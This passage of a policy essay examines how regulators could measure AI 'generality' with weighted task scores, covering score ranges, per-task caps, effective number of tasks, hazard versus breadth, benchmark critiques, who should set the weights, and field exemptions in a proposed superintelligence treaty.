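The advisers agree that the chess engine is narrow and the coding agent is general. They disagree only about the biology model, which counts as general under the hazard weights and narrow under the other two sets of weights. So the choice among these three weightings changes every score but only one of the three classifications.

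It would therefore make sense to publish the range as well as a single score. If the whole range is on one side of the cutoff, the regulator can classify the system without settling the argument about weights. If the range includes the cutoff, as it does for the biology model, the regulator has to defend a particular choice of weights, and the company and the public can see which choice decided the case.

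The regulator should declare the set of weightings before testing anything. Otherwise, a company with a system just above the cutoff could look for a reasonable-sounding weighting that puts it just below, and a rival could look for one that does the opposite.

### How spread out the weights should be

The range is useful only if the regulator excludes some weightings. A weighting that counts only chess would make the chess engine "general" again and the coding agent "narrow". If the regulator allowed every weighting, the ranges for all three systems would extend both above and below the cutoff.

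One solution is to limit each task's weight, as in the milder version of the worst-case score. A limit of 0.4 is below the cutoff, so no system can pass by being good at only one task.

| System | Range with any weights | Range with at most 0.4 per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess engine | 0–1.0 | 0–0.40 |
| Biology model | 0–0.9 | 0.06–0.42 |
| Coding agent | 0.3–0.9 | 0.40–0.68 |

The chess engine and the biology model are now narrow under every permitted weighting, and the coding agent is now the disputed case. It scores lowest when chess and biology each have a weight of 0.4 and writing has 0.2. It's hard to think of anyone who would defend those weights. The limit also rules out the work weights and the hazard weights, which people had reasons for. A limit alone is therefore too crude, and the regulator should probably require both a reason for each weighting and some minimum spread.

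The spread can be expressed as an *effective number of tasks*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_t w(t)^2}$$

The effective number is 4 when the four weights are equal and 1 when chess has all the weight. Competition authorities use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is. The effective number is only 1.8 for the work weights and 1.7 for the hazard weights, so neither adviser's average is much evidence of breadth.

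Splitting tasks, as with chess in the first section, gets around both rules. If biology were split into protein design, virology and genetics, each part would be under the limit, and the effective number of tasks would rise even though the biology model had learned nothing new. The limit therefore has to apply to groups of related tasks, and somebody has to decide which tasks are related. One sign that two tasks are related is that systems that do well on one tend to do well on the other, but this can change as developers build new kinds of systems.

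### Whether hazard weights measure generality or danger

The biology model passes under the hazard weights because it is very good at biology. It reaches 0.5 only when biology has at least half the weight. Its skill at biology might make it dangerous, which seems a good reason to regulate it, but in ordinary language it is still a specialist rather than a general system.

Even if the adviser's hazard weights bring the right systems under the rules, the label still matters because rules for general systems are usually designed with chatbots in mind. A duty to help thousands of other companies build products on a model safely is useful for a chatbot but would do little to stop someone from misusing a model that designs viruses. Preventing that misuse calls for controls on who can use the model and checks on DNA orders.

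A weighted average is also a bad measure of danger. Suppose another model scores 0.65 on biology and 0 on everything else. Its average under the hazard weights is 0.455, so it falls below the threshold, even if a score of 0.6 on biology is enough to help someone make a pathogen. Being unable to write software doesn't make the model's biology skills safer. For hazards of this kind, the regulator should set a separate limit for each dangerous ability.

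If generality and hazard were tested separately, the biology model would be classed as narrow but hazardous, and the chess engine as narrow and harmless. The coding agent would be classed as general, and the regulator would check its biology and software skills separately. This would remove much of the pressure to broaden the definition of "general" to cover every system that worries people.

Generality still matters for safety. A list of hazards includes only what somebody has thought of, and a system that can do many things is more likely to have a dangerous ability that isn't on the list. It may also be able to combine abilities, for instance by writing the software, persuading a supplier and planning the sequence of steps. Breadth is therefore a reasonable warning sign for unknown dangers, which is a reason to measure it with weights spread across many tasks rather than concentrated on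 known dangers.

### Values and the no-free-lunch theorem

Choosing between work weights and hazard weights means deciding what is important. In *Theory choice, non-epistemic values, and machine learning* (2020), the philosopher Ravit Dotan uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue for a much broader claim, that moral, social and practical values are essential even when scientists choose between theories.

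Dotan starts from the tie between learners and infers that accuracy alone can't favour one theory over another. The usual next step is to appeal to simplicity or some other feature that scientists associate with truth. But the theorem also covers learners that prefer simple theories, so she asks what purely scientific reason there could be for that preference. She thinks the natural response is to bring in other kinds of values. Earlier philosophers often defended a role for values because scientists have limited evidence and have to act before they are certain. If Dotan is right, scientists would need values even without those limits.

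The first step is open to Sterkenburg and Grünwald's objection that nobody has to accept the uniform weights that produce the tie. The last step is also doubtful. A hospital may care more about missing a cancer than about a false alarm, which is a good reason to trigger the alarm at a lower probability. But caring about cancer isn't evidence about whether a particular patient has it, so values can't fill the gap the theorem is supposed to leave.

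Dotan's conclusion is more convincing for measures of generality than for theories. Experiments can establish that the biology model scores 0.9 on biology and 0.1 on writing, but not how much writing should count compared with biology. That depends on the purpose of the classification, and people with different purposes can disagree about it without anyone being mistaken. This doesn't depend on any no-free-lunch theorem, so the theorem adds little to the argument that values are involved here.

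Raji, Bender and colleagues criticise researchers for hiding such choices. Their paper *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) takes its title from a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. They argue that influential benchmarks for images and language are like any real museum, with a finite collection that somebody picked and sorted. Researchers treated good results on these benchmarks as progress towards general abilities, although the tasks were limited and often chosen for convenience.

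The standard version of the ImageNet benchmark has 1,000 categories of image, and about 120 of them are breeds of dog. An average over categories therefore gives dogs about 12% of the weight. Many researchers regarded ImageNet as a test of vision in general, although nobody had argued that dogs make up that share of what there is to see.

Their criticism also applies to some recent definitions of generality. Dhar and colleagues write that an evaluator need only specify a diverse and representative sample of tasks, not a fixed list of essential ones. But a sample has to be representative of some larger set. Mazeika and colleagues could check how well their Upwork projects represented Upwork, and found that the projects took people about as long as a random sample of jobs there. There is no similar way to check whether a set of tasks represents "everything".

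Raji and colleagues prefer benchmarks with a specific, stated purpose. A definition can follow this advice and still use the word "general". Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He notes that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs. By this definition, he considers Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI. Someone who thinks physical work should count can see where they disagree with him.

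### Who should choose

A developer knows its own system best. It has the training data, can run tests before release, and may notice abilities that an outsider wouldn't think to look for. But it also has a strong interest in the result. It benefits from tasks that make the model look versatile when it is selling the model, and from tasks that make it look narrow when a regulator asks whether the rules for general systems apply.

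Such an interest doesn't always decide the outcome. Google designed Humanity's First Exam, yet a competitor's model came first, with 92.4% on the strict measure of consistency (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). This is mildly reassuring, but publishing an unflattering ranking harms a company much less than classifying its main product as subject to expensive rules. The EU lets companies make the initial classification themselves, but its criterion leaves them little room for choice.

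Independent evaluators have less at stake in any one model. Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first of 74 on the firm's own intelligence index. The page also lists it as the most expensive per task of 73 models, so a customer who counts cost could easily rank it lower. A private firm can combine tests however it likes, because customers who disagree can ignore the result. A company can't ignore a classification that takes away its right to sell its model, so it should be able to appeal.

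Regulators are more accountable. A court can overturn their decisions, legislators can change their powers, and they can be required to publish reasons. Their main weakness is lack of knowledge. They often learn about a new ability from the company that built it, and by the time they finish consulting on a list of tasks, models may have mastered most of it. For example, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Regulators can also have their own interests, such as protecting a domestic company or extending their authority.

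Standards bodies, the committees that write technical rules for an industry, can draw on many more experts than a regulator employs. They would be well suited to deciding how to run a biology test or how many attempts a model gets. But most of those experts work for companies, since few charities or universities can pay someone to attend meetings for years. Voters can't remove the members, and most people have never heard of them. These problems are minor when a committee is choosing the size of a screw, but they matter more when it is deciding whether the risk of a pandemic should count for more than office work.

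A public process is strongest on questions about what people want from AI and what they fear. Ordinary people know the answers, and a randomly selected panel of citizens has no product to sell. But they can't be expected to know which laboratory skills would be most useful to a terrorist, and a test of those skills may be too dangerous to publish.

Whoever runs a test can invite the public to suggest tasks and still control which ones count. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a three-week contest that Google is running alongside its exam, with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that leading models still fail. Anyone can suggest a task, but Google has already decided that only tasks the models fail will count. The entrants are also likely to be people who enjoy testing chatbots, not a cross-section of the people a law would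 affect.

These strengths suggest dividing the work. The public and its representatives could help decide what the classification is for and which kinds of task deserve weight, and technical experts could turn those decisions into tests. An evaluator with no financial interest could run the tests, using information the developer must provide. The regulator should make the final decision, because it's the only one of these groups that a company or citizen can take to court over the classification. This would be slower than letting companies choose, but the regulator would need the full procedure only for systems whose range includes the cutoff.

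### An exemption for safe fields

Some proposals exempt particular fields instead of measuring generality. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, draft a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than companies already use for leading models. An international body could exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and other fields its director-general considers safe.

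This has an advantage over a generality score because nobody has to decide how much chess counts compared with writing, and a company building a self-driving car can tell fairly easily whether it has a chance of an exemption. Asking whether a field is safe is also closer to the treaty's purpose than asking whether a system is narrow.

But a field describes what a developer intends to use a system for, which can be quite different from what the system can do. The biology model in the example is medical technology if its developer wants to cure diseases, but it also has the highest score under the hazard weights. A drug-discovery system like the one in the first section may be able to read papers and plan experiments in other fields, whatever its developer intended.

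The proposal lets the international body supervise exempted training, and that supervision would have to include tests of the finished system. A medical model could keep its exemption if it stayed below the cutoff under all the declared weightings and passed separate tests for dangerous abilities. The tests would have to be repeated after further training, since a few more months of it could make a specialist system much broader.

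The director-general's power to declare other fields safe is harder to justify, because one official would in effect decide for every country in the agreement which tasks don't count. An agent that is good enough at software development could help build the systems the treaty is supposed to prevent, even though most companies see software development as an ordinary commercial field.
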